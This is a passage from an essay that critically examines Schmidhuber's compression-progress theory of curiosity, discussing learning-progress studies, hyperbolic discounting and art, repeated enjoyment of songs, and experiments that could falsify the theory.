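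Younger children behave similarly. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found that 102 four-year-olds preferred characters that were newer and offered more learning progress. But researchers disagree about how to calculate progress. In Schmidhuber's formula, a decline in performance brings negative reward, whereas Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, want to count a decline as a reason to explore too. They call for experiments that can distinguish between the versions.

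### Why a preference for the middle proves little

Many studies have found that people are most curious about a subject when they know something about it, but not everything. *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning progress predicts this pattern only for some learning curves. Let c be a person's competence, from 0 to 1, and α the speed of learning. If learning is fastest at the start and then slows down, competence grows at the rate α(1 − c), which is highest at c = 0. If learning starts slowly, speeds up and slows down again, the rate is αc(1 − c), which is highest at c = 1/2.

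| Competence | Rate if learning is fastest at the start | Rate if learning starts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90α | 0.09α |
| 50% | 0.50α | 0.25α |
| 90% | 0.10α | 0.09α |

Someone who seeks progress would prefer the least familiar subject on the first curve and a half-learned one on the second. Whether the peak falls in the middle therefore doesn't prove or refute the theory.

Uncertainty can also produce a peak in the middle. Someone asked to name the hottest planet in the solar system may hesitate between Venus and Mercury and want to know the answer. If both seem equally likely, the answer (Venus) provides one bit of information. Information gain easily explains this curiosity, but compression progress explains it only if the answer also shortens the description of something the person already remembers, which the answers to many trivia questions probably do not.

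*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* found that the effort people expected made no difference to their curiosity. This counts against any theory based on the speed of learning. If the same knowledge takes twice as long to acquire, progress per minute is halved, so people should be less curious about it. The result could fit a theory in which curiosity is only the wish to know and people consider effort separately when deciding whether to act on it, but Schmidhuber's theory uses a single quantity for both.

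### Pleasure that needs pacing

Looks argues that people don't give later rewards full weight, as Schmidhuber's agent does. He cites evidence that people and many animals discount hyperbolically, so that a reward r that is t days away has approximately this value:

value = r / (1 + t)

Suppose a person can choose between a pleasure worth 10 on one day and one worth 15 the next day. Ten days before the first pleasure, the discounted values are 10/11, or 0.91, and 15/12, or 1.25, so the person plans to wait. When the first day comes, the values are 10 and 7.5, and the person takes the smaller pleasure. Someone who discounts by a constant factor per day never changes their mind in this way, because each day of delay shrinks both values by the same proportion.

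Looks applies this to a complex painting, which a viewer has to explore part by part. Schmidhuber recommends the sequence of glances that offers the most new, quickly learnable structure. A hyperbolic discounter can't keep to such a plan and takes the nearest insight even if this spoils later ones, which Looks calls premature satiation. He concludes that people prefer works that set the pace for them, even if a more patient person could get more pleasure from a work that does not. For example, a cinema audience can't skip to the end of a thriller, but the reader of a detective novel can. A reader who skips ahead finds the clues predictable and saves fewer bits on them.

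A defender of the theory can accept all this, because it concerns how people add up pleasures over time rather than where the pleasures come from. Compression progress could remain the reward, with hyperbolic weights added to the utility. But the theory would then need facts about human impatience to predict which works people like. Looks gives evidence for the discounting but not for its effect on taste. One could test that effect by showing the same film to two groups and letting only one skip ahead.

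### Favourite songs and favourite subjects

The theory implies that a song becomes boring once the listener has learned it, yet people replay their favourites for years. They may still be discovering details, or relearning parts they have forgotten. The song may also remind them of past pleasures, which Schmidhuber counts as external reward.

In Schmidhuber's theory, a familiar song can remain beautiful, but only an increase in beauty brings intrinsic reward, so someone who knows a song by heart and still loves it must be getting external reward. This is consistent, but it means compression progress is a better explanation of how people come to like their favourite music than of why they go on liking it. A fair test would play listeners unfamiliar melodies without personal associations many times, and measure both their enjoyment and how well they predict the next note. If enjoyment stayed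 high after the predictions had stopped improving, that would count against the theory.

People also care what the data are about, which is why Looks proposed giving different data different weights. *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* suggests that interest in social life isn't limited to humans. Schmidhuber could reply that other people fill so much of a person's memory that a new insight into human behaviour compresses many stored experiences. He could also treat the usefulness of social knowledge as external reward.

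Either reply is hard to check with the infant experiments, because Kidd and colleagues deliberately used arbitrary objects. They say that preferences typical of the species can outweigh the effect they found. Their results are about what guides attention when the subject matter is neutral, which it rarely is in art or gossip.

### Predictions that could fail

The most general objection is that the theory can explain almost any preference after the fact, because nobody can observe a person's compressor directly. Schmidhuber says, for instance, that many people prefer faces similar to their own because seeing themselves in the mirror influences their mental prototype of a face. But most people spend much more time looking at family and friends, and the theory would explain a preference for faces like those equally well.

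The same problem affects experiments. *No evidence for an attentional bias towards implicit temporal regularities* found that images appearing at regular intervals do not attract attention. One could have explained the opposite result by saying that people were learning the rhythm, but one can also explain this result by saying that they learned it at once or never noticed it.

To avoid this, researchers have to measure learning separately from interest and decide in advance how to calculate progress. The monster experiment did this, and so would the one Schmidhuber proposed in 2008, in which people rate their pleasure while learning to anticipate a sequence. But the experiments described here measured correct guesses, errors or changes in belief, and none measured saved bits.

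Researchers could test whether compression itself gives pleasure by asking people to memorise a list of numbers and then look for the rule behind it, without seeing any new data. One group would memorise ten numbers and another forty, with the same rule behind both lists. The rule saves more bits on the longer list, so if both groups found it equally quickly, Schmidhuber's formula would predict more pleasure in the second group. Equal pleasure in both groups would suggest that people enjoy learning the rule itself, however much data it compresses.
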